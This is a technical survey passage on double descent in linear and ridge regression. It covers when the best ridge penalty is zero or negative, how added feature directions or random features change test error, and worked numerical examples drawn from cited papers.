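The remaining effect in the last row is shrinkage. As p grows with n and d fixed, the dot product of two different inputs, divided by p, tends to $z\cdot z'/d$, while the squared length of one input, divided by p, tends to $\|z\|^2/d+1$. Multiplying both limits by d gives $z\cdot z'$ and $\|z\|^2+d$, so the minimum-norm fit becomes ridge regression on the hidden variables with penalty d. The best penalty is $d\sigma_\xi^2/\|a\|^2$, so the measurement noise shrinks the fit too much whenever the label noise variance $\sigma_\xi^2$ is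 below $\|a\|^2$.

Hastie and colleagues plot the error against the penalty for $\sigma_\xi=0.1$ and find that, at large p/n, the best non-negative penalty is zero. By the calculation above, the regression on 20 hidden variables needs a penalty of 0.2 but already has one of 20.

### When the best ridge penalty is zero or negative

For a given n and spectrum, the explicit penalty affects the predicted test error only through κ, and we can solve the equation for κ to get

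$$\delta=\kappa\Big(n-\sum_iL_i\Big).$$

The tail sets the value of κ at δ = 0, and a positive δ can only raise it. If the best κ is lower than this value, the best δ is negative. A negative δ can't be interpreted as a penalty on the length of the coefficient vector, but the formula $X^T(XX^T+\delta I)^{-1}y$ still works as long as −δ is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of $XX^T$. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) finds that, in a model where added noise acts as a ridge penalty, the best explicit penalty is the best total penalty minus the penalty the noise already provides.

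Minimising the general formula for tail A gives these penalties.

| Location of the signal | Signal energy | Best δ | Excess risk at δ = 0 | Excess risk at best δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | σ² | 4.2 | 0.109σ² | 0.105σ² |
| Head | 10σ² | −4 | 0.204σ² | 0.167σ² |
| Tail | σ² | about 20,000 | 1.18σ² | 1.00σ² |

For the tail signal, the best penalty is so large that the model predicts almost zero everywhere.

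In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) found the effect in gene-expression data from the livers of 64 rats. They predicted ten clinical measurements by ridge regression and chose the penalty by cross-validation. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a clearly positive penalty was best. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the measurements, and for four others a near-zero penalty did almost as well as the best penalty.

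To study the cause, they simulated 64 samples of p features in which every pair has covariance 0.1 and all the coefficients are equal. Σ then has one leading direction, with eigenvalue 1 + 0.1p, and p − 1 tail directions with eigenvalue 1. Because the coefficients are equal, the whole signal lies in the leading direction. Its energy is ten times that of the noise. The best penalty turned negative at about p = 600 and reached −150 at p = 1,000. By the general formula, it turns negative near p = 570 and is also −150 at p = 1,000. However, the gain is small. The formula gives a drop in test error from only 1.257σ² to 1.243σ².

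Kobak and colleagues tested this explanation in a further simulation. They took the model with p = 50, where the best penalty is 31, and added q random predictors of variance 1. As q increased, the error of the minimum-norm fit on the original predictors eventually reached a minimum and then rose. The best explicit penalty reached zero at about the same q and became negative as more random predictors were added. They also proved that adding q random predictors of variance δ/q reproduces ridge regression with penalty δ exactly in the limit q → ∞. In the simulation, about 200 random predictors were nearly enough to reproduce it.

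Negative penalties can be risky on real data. Kobak and colleagues used 2,000 random nonlinear features to predict the value of handwritten digits, with 100 training sets of 64 images each. In 80 of the sets, the smallest eigenvalue of $XX^T$ exceeded 100, and the best penalty averaged over these was about −80. In the other 20, the error diverged at some penalty between −100 and 0.

### How strong and how well aligned the signal must be

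Wu and Xu work out the sign of the best penalty for general spectra as n and p grow together. Their condition becomes easier to interpret in terms of learnability. Let $b_i=\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2}(1-L_i)^2$ be the signal energy that shrinkage removes in direction i. Lowering δ slightly below zero reduces the test error if and only if

$$\frac{\sum_ib_iL_i}{\sigma^2+\sum_ib_i}\;>\;\frac{\sum_iL_i^2(1-L_i)}{\sum_iL_i(1-L_i)},$$

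with every $L_i$ taken at δ = 0. To see where this comes from, consider a small increase in κ. It lowers the noise multiplier at a rate that depends only on the spectrum, which gives the right-hand side. It also raises $b_i$ at a relative rate of $2L_i/\kappa$, which is fastest in the leading directions. Label noise does not grow with κ, so it only dilutes the average on the left.

If the coefficients are evenly spread and there is no noise, the two sides are equal and δ = 0 is best. Wu and Xu call the signal *aligned* with the inputs if the squared coefficients tend to be larger where the eigenvalues are larger. Alignment makes the left side larger, so without noise the best penalty is negative. If the squared coefficients tend to be smaller where the eigenvalues are larger, the best penalty is positive even without noise. Alignment depends on $\theta_i^{*2}$, not the energy $\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2}$,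 so a signal can have most of its energy in the head without being aligned. When p < n, the best penalty is never negative, because the unpenalised fit has no shrinkage to cancel.

*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) associates zero or negative optima with high dimension and a moderate signal-to-noise ratio. How strong the signal must be varies a great deal, as the condition shows for the examples so far and for one of Wu and Xu's spectra:

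| Setting | Signal energy above which a negative δ helps |
|---|---|
| Latent space model, p → ∞ | 1 × noise variance |
| Tail A, signal in the head | 2.1 × noise variance |
| Kobak and colleagues' simulation, p = 1,000 | 4.9 × noise variance |
| Three quarters of directions with variance 1 and a quarter with variance 5, p = 2n, squared coefficients proportional to λ_i | 45 × noise variance |

In the last setting, the head and tail differ by only a factor of five and there are few tail directions per sample, so the noise quickly becomes more harmful as κ falls. The threshold in Kobak and colleagues' simulation falls as p grows with n fixed. It tends to 0.1, the covariance between features, by the same argument as for the latent space model.

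For inputs with independent coordinates and coefficients with random signs, Tsigler and Bartlett prove that the best penalty is negative when three conditions hold. First, the effective rank jumps to far above n at the boundary between head and tail. Second, both parts of the variance, σ²k/n and σ²n/R_k, are well below the bias from shrinking the head. Third, the signal energy in the tail is also well below that bias.

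For tail A, the head bias is about 1% of the head's signal energy. The theorem therefore requires the head's energy to be at least 10σ² times an unspecified constant, and the tail's energy to be at most about 1% of the head's. Tsigler and Bartlett leave open whether their conditions are necessary. Wu and Xu's condition suggests they are not, since head energy of 2.1σ² is enough with tail A, and without label noise the tail can hold nearly as much energy as the head.

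The theorem's conditions are stricter because it guarantees a larger improvement. Tsigler and Bartlett's preprint gives an example with k leading directions of equal variance and about p tail directions of a smaller equal variance λ. The eigenvalues of the tail part of $XX^T$ lie around pλ, with a spread of order $\lambda\sqrt{np}$. A negative penalty can therefore cancel nearly all of the tail's shrinkage and leave only a multiple ξ of that spread. This multiplies the bound on the head bias by about ξ²n/p and changes the variance from σ²(k/n + n/p) to about σ²(k/n + 1/ξ²). With ξ² of order n/k, the variance stays of order σ²k/n while the head bias shrinks to a fraction of order n²/(kp) of its previous size. If the noise is low enough and the tail contains no signal, the improvement over any non-negative penalty can be arbitrarily large.

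### One strong direction

If the head helps the fit recover signal, it may seem that aligning the signal with a leading direction must lower the error. Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, find that it can raise it. They study a *spiked covariance*, which here has one direction of variance 1 + s and p − 1 of variance 1, and derive the exact limit of the minimum-norm fit's error as n and p grow together. For ‖θ*‖ = 1, the bias is

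$$\frac{\gamma(\gamma-1)(1+s)}{(s+\gamma)^2}\ \text{ if θ* lies along the spike,}\qquad 1-\frac1\gamma\ \text{ if it is perpendicular.}$$

An aligned signal gives a lower error than a perpendicular one only if s > γ(γ − 2). For example, with γ = 10 and s = 10, the bias is 2.5 for an aligned signal and 0.9 for a perpendicular one. As γ → ∞, the aligned error diverges if s grows more slowly than γ² and vanishes if s grows faster. Li and Sonthalia describe this as overfitting that becomes catastrophic before it becomes benign.

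This result depends on holding the length of θ* fixed. An aligned signal then has energy 1 + s, so a stronger spike also makes the labels vary more. In the example, the aligned fit loses 2.5 of 11 units of energy, or 23%, while the perpendicular fit loses 90% of 1 unit. The fraction lost along the spike is γ(γ − 1)/(s + γ)², which is below 1 − 1/γ for every s > 0 and falls as s grows. Alignment with the spike therefore always helps when signal energy is fixed. In the "catastrophic" cases, the signal energy grows without limit.

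A different obstacle arises when each input is the sum of a spike part and a background part, and the labels depend on the two parts with different coefficients, but the regression uses only their sum. Li and Sonthalia show that if training and test data follow the same distribution, the excess risk then does not vanish as γ → ∞, however strong the spike. The mismatch between the coefficients also acts like label noise near the threshold, so an aligned signal can produce double descent even with noiseless labels.

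## When does adding a group of directions lower the error, and when does it raise it?

To see what extra parameters do, fix one population problem with d eigendirections and let the model use p of them. The signal, the noise variance and the sample size stay the same as p grows. Directions outside the model still affect the labels, where their signal acts as extra noise, so the general formula for test error becomes

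$$E\approx M\Big(\sigma^2+\sum_{\text{included}}\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2}(1-L_i)^2+\sum_{\text{omitted}}\lambda_j\theta_j^{*2}\Big),\qquad \frac1M=1-\frac1n\sum_{\text{included}}L_i^2 .$$

Adding a direction with learnability L changes E in three ways:

- If the direction carries signal, the fit can now recover part of it, and only a fraction (1 − L)² of its energy still counts as error.
- The effective ridge κ rises, which shrinks every other coefficient. The model then misses more signal elsewhere but also fits less noise there.
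- The direction takes L units of the fixed learnability budget of n and adds L² to the sum that determines M.

### Ninety directions and three ways to add more

Take n = 100, σ² = 1 and 90 directions of variance 1, with a total signal energy of 1 spread evenly over them. Least squares is unbiased here, so its test error is M = 1/(1 − 90/100) = 10.

Adding 20 directions of variance 1 that carry no signal brings the total to 110 equal directions. The budget equation 110/(1 + κ) = 100 then gives κ = 0.1 and a learnability of 0.909 for every direction. The squared learnabilities sum to 90.9, so M = 11. The fit also misses (1 − 0.909)² = 0.8% of the signal energy, so the test error is 11 × 1.008 ≈ 11.1.

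If we instead add 10,000 signal-free directions of variance 0.001, the equation becomes

$$100=\frac{90}{1+\kappa}+\frac{10}{0.001+\kappa},$$

so κ ≈ 0.316. The original directions have learnability 0.76 and use 68.4 units of the budget. The other 31.6 units go to the new directions, at about 0.003 each. The squares sum to 52.0 for the original directions and only 0.1 for the new ones, so M ≈ 2.09. The fit misses 5.8% of the signal energy, which makes the test error 2.09 × 1.058 ≈ 2.2.

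An explicit penalty of δ = 10 on the original 90 directions has nearly the same effect. The equation for κ is then the one above without the 0.001, which simplifies to κ² = 0.1.

| Added directions | κ | Learnability of the original 90 | Noise multiplier M | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 of variance 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 | 11.1 |
| 20 of variance 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
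| 10,000 of variance 0.001 | 0.316 | 0.76 | 2.09 | 2.21 |
| None, with penalty δ = 10 | 0.316 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| 90,000 of variance 0.001 | 1.43 | 0.41 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| 10,000 of variance 1 | 99.9 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.00 |

The large-n formula gives values that are slightly too low this close to the interpolation threshold. The exact formula of Belkin and colleagues gives 11 and 12.2 for the first two rows.

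Adding directions can raise the error even when their variance is small. Adding twenty directions of variance 0.001 nearly doubles the error, because the original 90 leave ten units of the budget and the new ones use all ten, at about half a unit each.

Test error drops from 10 to 2.2, but that is still worse than the error of 2 from predicting zero. The total added variance of 10 is too small a penalty for such a weak signal. The best penalty is 90, which 90,000 low-variance directions provide. With 10,000 directions of variance 1, the penalty is so large that the model predicts almost zero everywhere.

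Kobak and colleagues proved that many small random predictors reproduce ridge regression. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) concludes more generally that whenever the best ridge penalty is positive, a model with suitably scaled noise features outperforms one that uses only the original data. This explains why useless features can improve an unpenalised fit, although someone who can choose a penalty directly gains nothing from adding them.

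### The effect of one more direction

We can also calculate the effect of a single direction. Suppose p > n and δ = 0. The learnabilities must still sum to n after the new direction takes its share L, so κ rises by a fraction of about ML/n. If the new direction has signal energy s, expanding the formula for E to first order gives

$$\frac{\Delta E}{E}\approx\frac{ML}{n}\Big[\underbrace{L}_{\text{budget}}+\underbrace{2(B-A)}_{\text{higher }\kappa}-\underbrace{\frac{ns}{E}(2-L)}_{\text{signal}}\Big].$$

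Here B and A are the left and right sides of the condition that Wu and Xu derived for a negative ridge penalty, with omitted signal counted as noise. A is an average learnability that depends only on the spectrum, and B measures how quickly the missed signal grows with κ. If A exceeds B, more shrinkage would help, and a signal-free direction lowers the error if L < 2(A − B), which always holds for a direction of very small variance. If B exceeds A, shrinkage is already too strong, and every signal-free direction raises the error.

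For ordinary least squares with p < n, there is no shrinkage and every learnability is 1. The rule becomes very simple: a new direction lowers the test error only if

$$s>\frac En .$$

In the 90-direction example, each direction has a signal energy of 1/90 ≈ 0.011. With no features in the model, E/n is 0.02, so even the first direction isn't worth adding. E/n rises to 0.1 by the time least squares uses all 90. With the 10,000 small directions in the model, however, another direction of variance 1 needs a signal energy of only about 0.006 to lower the error, so directions that would have harmed the least-squares fit become worth adding.

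### When features without signal help

By the rule for least squares, adding a feature with no signal can never lower the expected error while p < n. *Multiple Descent* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves this for any input distribution. The prediction at a new input x is a weighted sum of the training labels. For p ≤ n, the weight vector w is the shortest one that satisfies $X^Tw=x$, and the noise adds σ²‖w‖² to the expected squared error. A new feature adds one more equation for w to satisfy, so the new shortest solution cannot be shorter than the old one.

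In the overparameterised range, however, adding signal-free features can lower the error. *Estimation under Model Misspecification with Fake Features* (2022) proves that the expected error can have a local minimum at a positive number of such features in this range. For some signal strengths, the expected error is lower even with infinitely many of them than with none.

*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* tests this by simulation with n = 50. The models use 25, 50 or 75 informative predictors of variance 1 and then add signal-free predictors of the same variance. With 25 informative predictors, the best model is underparameterised, but with 50 or 75, the error is lowest after its peak.

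Under the exact formula of Belkin and colleagues, once a model includes all the informative predictors, its error depends on p but not on how many of them are informative. In the runs with signal energy 1 and σ² = 0.25, the lowest error past the threshold is therefore about 1.0, near p = 102, whether 25, 50 or 75 predictors are informative. With 25, least squares on just those predictors does much better, with an error of 0.51. If the signal is spread evenly over 50 or 75 predictors, no model with p < n has a lower error than predicting zero, which gives 1.25. In the 75-predictor case, adding the 27 signal-free predictors between p = 75 and p = 102 lowers the error from 1.10 to 1.0 by shrinking the coefficients.

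If we keep adding signal-free predictors of variance 1, all the coefficients shrink to zero and the error returns to 1.25. The paper uses this to argue that the amount of shrinkage matters more than the number of parameters. It also objects that an analyst has to construct the noise predictors used by Kobak and colleagues, which are scaled so that their variance falls as their number grows. Irrelevant variables in a real data set can have any variance, and the usual practice of standardising every variable to variance 1 gives them the same variance as informative ones.

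### Adding features in order of decreasing variance

A natural order is to add the directions of largest variance first. For p ≤ n, least squares on the p leading eigenvectors is called *principal component regression*. Xu and Hsu (2019) extend it past p = n in *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression* by taking the minimum-norm fit. They assume Gaussian inputs with d > n uncorrelated features, and average over true coefficients that are uncorrelated with variance 1. Direction j therefore has an average signal energy of λ_j, so directions with more variance also carry more signal on average.

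For λ_j = j^(−a) with any a > 0 and no label noise, the full model provably has a lower limiting error than any model with p < n. As p increases, the error falls to a minimum at some p* below n, rises to a peak at p = n, and ends below its value at p* when the model includes every direction.

The general formula gives both test errors. At the best p below n, adding the next direction barely changes the error, so E/n = λ_{p*} and the test error is nλ_{p*}. The full model has test error nκ. The table below uses d = 1,000 and n = 300, as in the plots of Xu and Hsu. Its last column gives the noise variance above which the best small model has a lower test error than the full unpenalised one.

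| Variances | Total signal energy | Best p below n | Its error without noise | Full model without noise | Noise variance at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/j | 7.5 | 87 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 1/j² | 1.64 | 163 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

Without noise, the full model has the lower error mainly because the coefficients are assumed to be evenly spread. If they are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the minimum-norm fit on all the features is their posterior mean given noiseless labels, so no other predictor, including one that drops features, can have a lower average error. Only the size of the gap, which does not vanish as d grows, is specific to these spectra.

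Xu and Hsu prove that, with noise, the full model still beats every model with p < n when a < 1, while for a > 1 the best p is a vanishing fraction of n. The change at a = 1 is sharp partly because they hold σ² fixed as d grows, while the signal beyond any fixed fraction of the directions grows without limit for a < 1 and vanishes for a > 1. At a fixed size, the change is gradual. The full model remains better with noise of up to 38% of the signal energy when the variances fall as 1/j, but only up to 0.5% when they fall as 1/j². An explicit penalty of δ = σ² would make the full model the posterior mean again, so the small model has lower error only because the full model has no penalty.

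Selecting eigenvectors also requires knowing Σ. Xu and Hsu suggest estimating it from plentiful unlabelled inputs, but their analysis does not include the error in that estimate. The full model does not need the eigenvectors because it uses every feature.

### Well-chosen and randomly chosen features

When all variances are equal, the spectrum can't be used to choose the order in which to add directions. In Belkin and colleagues' example with n = 40, d = 100 and σ² = 0.04, the full model has lower error than every model with p ≤ 40 features taken in random order, but higher error than the model with only the 14 or so most useful features. They call the order of usefulness "prescient".

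The rule s > E/n accounts for both results. In random order, every feature has a signal energy of 0.01 on average, but E/n is already 1.04/40 = 0.026 for the first feature. In prescient order, the energies fall as 1/j². The 14th feature has a signal energy of 0.0031, just above E/n, which is about 0.0030, and the 15th has only 0.0027.

Past the peak, the error in the prescient order falls to about 0.44 near p = 53 and then rises to 0.67 for the full model, because the later features add little signal but have the same variance as the early ones. In random order, the error keeps falling all the way to p = 100.

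Belkin and colleagues associate prescient selection with scientific work, where people design or curate the features, and random selection with machine learning, where features are plentiful but individually weak. This seems fair, but the prescient order depends on the true coefficients, which no one fitting the model knows.

New inputs can also strengthen an existing direction instead of adding a separate one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* plots double descent for a linear model in which every feature is the label plus independent noise. Adding features to this model strengthens the direction they share, as in the latent space model.

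### How to produce several peaks

The error curve can have many peaks and descents. Chen and colleagues study features that are independent but not identically distributed, and begin with the case θ* = 0, where the labels are pure noise. They prove that, for any chosen sequence of rises and falls from p = n + 8 onwards, the feature distributions can be chosen so that the expected error follows it.

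Adding a Gaussian feature with a small enough variance v lowers the error. The extra shrinkage reduces the error in proportion to v, while the noise fitted in the new direction increases it only in proportion to v². The single-direction formula has the same structure. With no signal, its bracket is L − 2A, and L is close to v/κ when v is small.

To make the error rise, Chen and colleagues use a feature whose values cluster narrowly around 0, −μ and μ, with probability one third each. If all n training values fall near 0 and the new input's value is near ±μ, the fit multiplies a coefficient learned from tiny values by a large input. They can make the average increase in error as large as they like by making μ large and the clusters narrow.

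However, all n training values fall in the central cluster with probability $3^{-n}$, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ for n = 100, so no simulation would show the increase that the proof relies on. On a typical training set, the feature acts like a direction of very large variance, with L ≈ 1. By the single-direction formula, such a direction raises the noise error only if A < ½, which for equal-variance features means p > 2n. Between p = n and p = 2n, adding the feature would usually lower the error slightly, even though the average error rises.

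Chen and colleagues extend the result to random nonzero coefficients that are small enough relative to the noise. Here each new feature also adds its own signal to the labels, so the problem changes with p. They note that such complicated curves rarely appear in practice without careful construction, and that reordering the same features can produce a different curve.

Ordinary Gaussian features can produce several peaks on typical training sets if their variances form well-separated groups. Suppose n = 100 and the labels are pure noise. Add 1,000 directions of variance 10⁻⁶, followed by 1,000 of variance 1. The general formula gives:

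| Directions in the model | p | Noise multiplier M |
|---|---|---|
| 100 small | 100 | ∞ |
| 1,000 small | 1,000 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 small and 50 large | 1,050 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 small and 100 large | 1,100 | about 160 |
| 1,000 small and 200 large | 1,200 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 small and 1,000 large | 2,000 | 1.11 |

The second peak comes when there are just enough large directions to fit the labels on their own. The fit then relies almost entirely on them, but the small directions still act as a tiny penalty, which keeps the peak finite. If the large directions were added first, the only peak would be at p = 100.

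*Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* (2022) derives exact error curves for spectra with separated groups and shows that these curves can have any number of descents. Its plotted examples have three and four groups, with feature scales a factor of 100 apart. The peaks between descents occur even without label noise, because signal in the low-variance groups acts as noise while the model is fitting the higher-variance groups.

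### Polynomial features

Fitting a curve with polynomials is a familiar example of adding directions in order. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) fit noisy samples of a function on [−1, 1] with the first p Legendre polynomials, which increase in degree and are uncorrelated when the inputs are uniformly distributed. In the usual scaling, the degree-j polynomial has variance 1/(2j + 1). High-degree polynomials therefore need larger coefficients to have the same effect, so the minimum-norm fit is biased towards low degrees.

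Lavie and colleagues change the scaling so that the variance falls as j^(−k), and add up the test errors for three target functions: the arctangent, a function that is zero for negative inputs and rises linearly for positive ones, and a weighted sum of the first 30 polynomials. When p < n, k has no effect because least squares gives the same predictions however we scale the features, but p needs careful tuning. When p > n, almost any large p works about equally well, and k matters, but a wide range of k values gives good results.

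The general formula suggests why the range is wide. Treating the polynomials as 500 independent features, with n = 50, gives:

| Scaling exponent k | Learnability of the fifth feature | Noise multiplier M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2.1 |

With equal variances, the noise adds little error, but the fit loses most of the low-degree signal. A steeper scaling recovers more of that signal but also fits more noise, so the effects on the error partly cancel. These numbers are only a rough guide, because polynomials of a single input are not independent. Lavie and colleagues call the overfitting at k = 1 benign, but a multiplier of 1.36 still adds about a third of the noise variance to the error.

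*Overparameterization and generalization error* (2020) derives exact errors for a similar model with sines and cosines, and shows that weights favouring smooth functions can make the best overparameterised fit more accurate than the best underparameterised one. These weights help only if the target is smooth, because they put the signal of a rapidly oscillating target in the tail.

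## What happens when the added parameters are random combinations of the inputs?

So far, each new parameter has brought in a particular direction, and its effect has depended on which one. Random combinations take that choice away. The task stays fixed, with its d inputs, its spectrum, θ* and σ², but the model sees the inputs only through m features

$$f_j(x)=\frac{w_j\cdot x}{\sqrt m},\qquad j=1,\dots,m .$$

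We draw the entries of each $w_j$ independently from a standard normal distribution, once, and keep them fixed. We then apply ridge regression or the minimum-norm fit to the m features, so the model has m parameters.

Predictions are still linear in x, but the coefficient vector has to be a combination of the $w_j$, which usually rules out θ* when m < d. This restriction weakens as m grows. The dot product between two inputs' feature vectors is an average of m terms $(w_j\cdot x)(w_j\cdot x')$, which tends to $x\cdot x'$ as m goes to infinity. Ridge predictions depend on the inputs only through such dot products, so they approach those of ridge regression on the original inputs.

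The features can also be nonlinear, for example $\max(0,w_j\cdot x)/\sqrt m$. The model is then a neural network with one hidden layer of m units, whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values while training changes the last layer. Adding random features is the closest thing in linear regression to widening a network. Simon and colleagues write a general random feature as $\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\zeta_i(w)\phi_i(x)$, where the functions $\phi_i$ are uncorrelated and correspond to the eigendirections. If we replace $\zeta_i$ and $\phi_i$ with independent Gaussians, the nonlinear case becomes the linear one with a different, possibly infinite, spectrum.

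### Two shrinkage levels

There are now two sources of randomness, the n samples and the m features, and each adds shrinkage. The equation for the effective ridge κ applies once to each.

First hold the features fixed. Regression on them is ordinary ridge regression, so it has an effective ridge of its own, which we call ρ. But the spectrum it acts on is the random spectrum of the m features. To get back to the original eigenvalues, average over the $w_j$. This is the same calculation as before, with the m random vectors in place of the n samples and mρ in place of the penalty δ. The result is the pair of equations that Simon and colleagues use:

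$$n=\sum_iL_i+\frac{\delta}{\rho},\qquad m=\sum_iL_i+\frac{m\rho}{\kappa},\qquad L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}.$$

(They write κ for ρ and γ for κ. The symbols here keep κ as the level at which a direction's learnability is ½.) Eliminating ρ leaves one equation for κ:

$$\delta=\kappa\Big(n-\sum_iL_i\Big)\Big(1-\frac1m\sum_iL_i\Big).$$

As m grows without limit, the last factor tends to 1, ρ and κ become equal, and we recover the earlier equation for κ.

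The terms δ/ρ and mρ/κ can't be negative, so total learnability is at most min(n, m). As the penalty tends to zero, the total reaches this bound, provided the spectrum has at least min(n, m) nonzero eigenvalues. The fit projects the signal onto the span of m random vectors and then onto an n-dimensional space that the samples determine, so it can't preserve more than min(n, m) dimensions.

The test error formula of Simon and colleagues looks complicated, but it rearranges into something close to the general formula:

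$$E\approx\frac{\sigma^2+\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2}(1-L_i)(1-hL_i)}{1-\frac1n\sum_iL_i\,(1-h+hL_i)},\qquad h=\frac{m-\sum_iL_i}{m-\sum_iL_i^2}.$$

The value of h lies between 0 and 1 and tends to 1 as m grows. In that limit, the two sums again contain the squares $(1-L_i)^2$ and $L_i^2$. A small h makes both sums larger, so at the same κ the fit misses more signal and multiplies the noise by a larger factor.

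Simon and colleagues derive the formula without a rigorous proof. Defilippis and others later justified the Gaussian replacement for a single random-feature model, with a bound on the relative error, according to *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024).

### With the best penalty, more features never raise the error

Simon and colleagues use the formula to prove that, for any spectrum and any θ*, increasing n, m or both never raises the test error if the ridge penalty is set to its best non-negative value for each n and m. Such an increase strictly lowers the error if there is any signal that the features can capture.

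The proof is short. Suppose a penalty δ is best for some n and m, and gives an effective ridge κ.

- If we add samples, we can raise δ so that κ stays the same. The learnabilities and h are then unchanged, and so is the numerator. The denominator gets closer to 1 because the sum in it is divided by a larger n.
- If we add features, we can again raise δ to keep κ the same. The learnabilities don't change, but h increases, and a larger h lowers the numerator and raises the denominator.

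So some penalty for the larger problem works better than the best penalty for the smaller one, and the larger problem's best penalty works at least as well as that.

The earlier proof for inputs of equal variance, in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, is exact at every n and m rather than a statement about a large-size formula. For samples, it starts from the best penalty, dσ²/‖θ*‖², which makes the expected excess risk

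$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\sigma^2}{s_i^2+\delta},$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values of $X$, including zeros. An extra sample can't lower any singular value, so it can't raise the sum. The same paper conjectured that extra samples are also harmless for Gaussian inputs of unequal variance. Simon and colleagues regard their theorem as settling this, though strictly it does so only where the formula is accurate.

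Tuned ridge regression gets worse as p grows with ‖θ*‖ fixed because the task itself becomes harder, so this finding doesn't conflict with the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of new feature. For example, adding a signal-free input of variance 1 to a model with equal-variance inputs raises the tuned error, because the penalty can't shrink the useless input without also shrinking the useful ones. A new random combination, by contrast, comes from the same distribution as the old ones, so it carries the same mixture of signal and irrelevant variation.

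### Without a penalty, the peak returns

Bach analyses the minimum-norm fit on random projections, with no penalty at all. His bias and variance add up to a test error of

$$\begin{cases}\dfrac{n}{n-m}\Big[\sigma^2+\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2}(1-L_i)\Big] & m<n,\\[2.5ex] E_\infty+\dfrac{n}{m-n}\Big[\sigma^2+\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2}(1-L_i)\Big] & m>n.\end{cases}$$

The learnabilities sum to m in the first line and to n in the second. $E_\infty$ is the test error of the minimum-norm fit on the original inputs.

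For m < n, adding features has two opposing effects. It lets the model capture more signal, which shrinks the bracket, but it also increases the factor in front, which diverges at m = n. With equal variances and d > n, the second effect is always larger, because the bias is the signal energy times (1 − m/d)/(1 − m/n), which increases with m. Bach points out that this is why earlier studies of random projections with equal variances never found the classical U-shape before the peak. An uneven spectrum can produce a U-shape because the first few random features already capture much of the signal in the leading eigendirections.

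For m > n, κ no longer depends on m, so the learnabilities do not change and increasing m only shrinks the second term, in proportion to n/(m − n). Error therefore keeps falling as m grows beyond the peak, for every spectrum and every θ*. Adding eigendirections does not guarantee this.

Even with a benign spectrum, overfitting is benign only if m, the number of random combinations, is much larger than n. With tail A and n = 100, the minimum-norm fit on the original inputs has a noise multiplier of 1.10, which is the limit as m grows. The multiplier is 2.10 with 200 random combinations of those inputs and 1.20 with 1,100.

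One of Bach's examples has n = 200, d = 400, eigenvalues proportional to 1/i that add up to 1, a signal energy of 1 and σ² = ¼. With coefficients spread evenly over the eigenvectors, the formulas give these excess risks:

| Random features m | No penalty | Penalty δ = 0.25 | Best penalty for each m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 200 | ∞ | 0.48 | 0.45 |
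| 400 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 800 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| m → ∞ | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Without a penalty, the best model below the threshold has about 40 features and an excess risk of 0.74. Above the threshold, an unpenalised model needs about 600 features, three times the number of samples, to do better. With the best penalty, a model with 100 features does as well as an unpenalised one with infinitely many.

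The best penalty falls with width, from about 1.9 at m = 50 to 0.25 in the limit, but a fixed penalty of 0.25 still removes the peak, and from 400 features on it gives almost the same error as the best penalty. The theorem doesn't guarantee this. Ruben and colleagues note that error can rise with width at a particular penalty, and the first column is the extreme case. Simon and colleagues show that, at any fixed penalty, widening lowers κ and so raises every learnability. The bias, averaged over samples and features, therefore always falls, and any rise in error comes from variance.

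Features past m = 400 help too, although they add no information about the inputs. They even out chance differences in how strongly the random vectors represent each direction. If the inputs are available, regressing on them directly gives the last row of the table. Bach likewise notes that we can get the minimum-norm fit for m → ∞ without solving a problem with a huge m.

### How the spectrum sets the gain from width

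To isolate the error caused by a limited number of features, let n go to infinity with m fixed. Total learnability then tends to m, h tends to 0 and the denominator of the test error tends to 1, which leaves

$$E=\sigma^2+\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2}(1-L_i),\qquad \sum_iL_i=m .$$

Simon and colleagues believe this limit is new. It resembles the bias of a fit with m samples, except that 1 − L_i is not squared.

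Take the power law λ_i = i^(−α) with α > 1 and let every squared coefficient average 1. Since $\lambda_i(1-L_i)=\kappa L_i$, the sum is simple:

$$\sum_i\lambda_i(1-L_i)=\kappa\sum_iL_i=\kappa m .$$

As in the derivation of tempered overfitting, with m in place of n, κ is about $(J_1/m)^\alpha$, where $J_1=\int_0^\infty dx/(1+x^\alpha)$. The error from finite width is therefore

$$\kappa m\approx J_1^{\alpha}\,m^{-(\alpha-1)} .$$

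For α = 2, $J_1=\pi/2$ and the error is about 2.47/m, so doubling the number of features halves it. Using the m leading eigenvectors instead would give an error of about 1/m. Choosing features at random therefore makes the error about 2.5 times as large here but doesn't change the exponent of m.

The exponent depends on the signal as well as the spectrum. If the signal energy in direction i falls as i^(−b) with 1 < b < α + 1, the same integral approximation gives an error proportional to $m^{-(b-1)}$ (the case above is b = α). In this range, the error falls faster with width when the signal is more concentrated in the leading directions. For b > α + 1, most of the error comes from those directions, where 1 − L_i is about κ/λ_i, and the error falls no faster than $m^{-\alpha}$.

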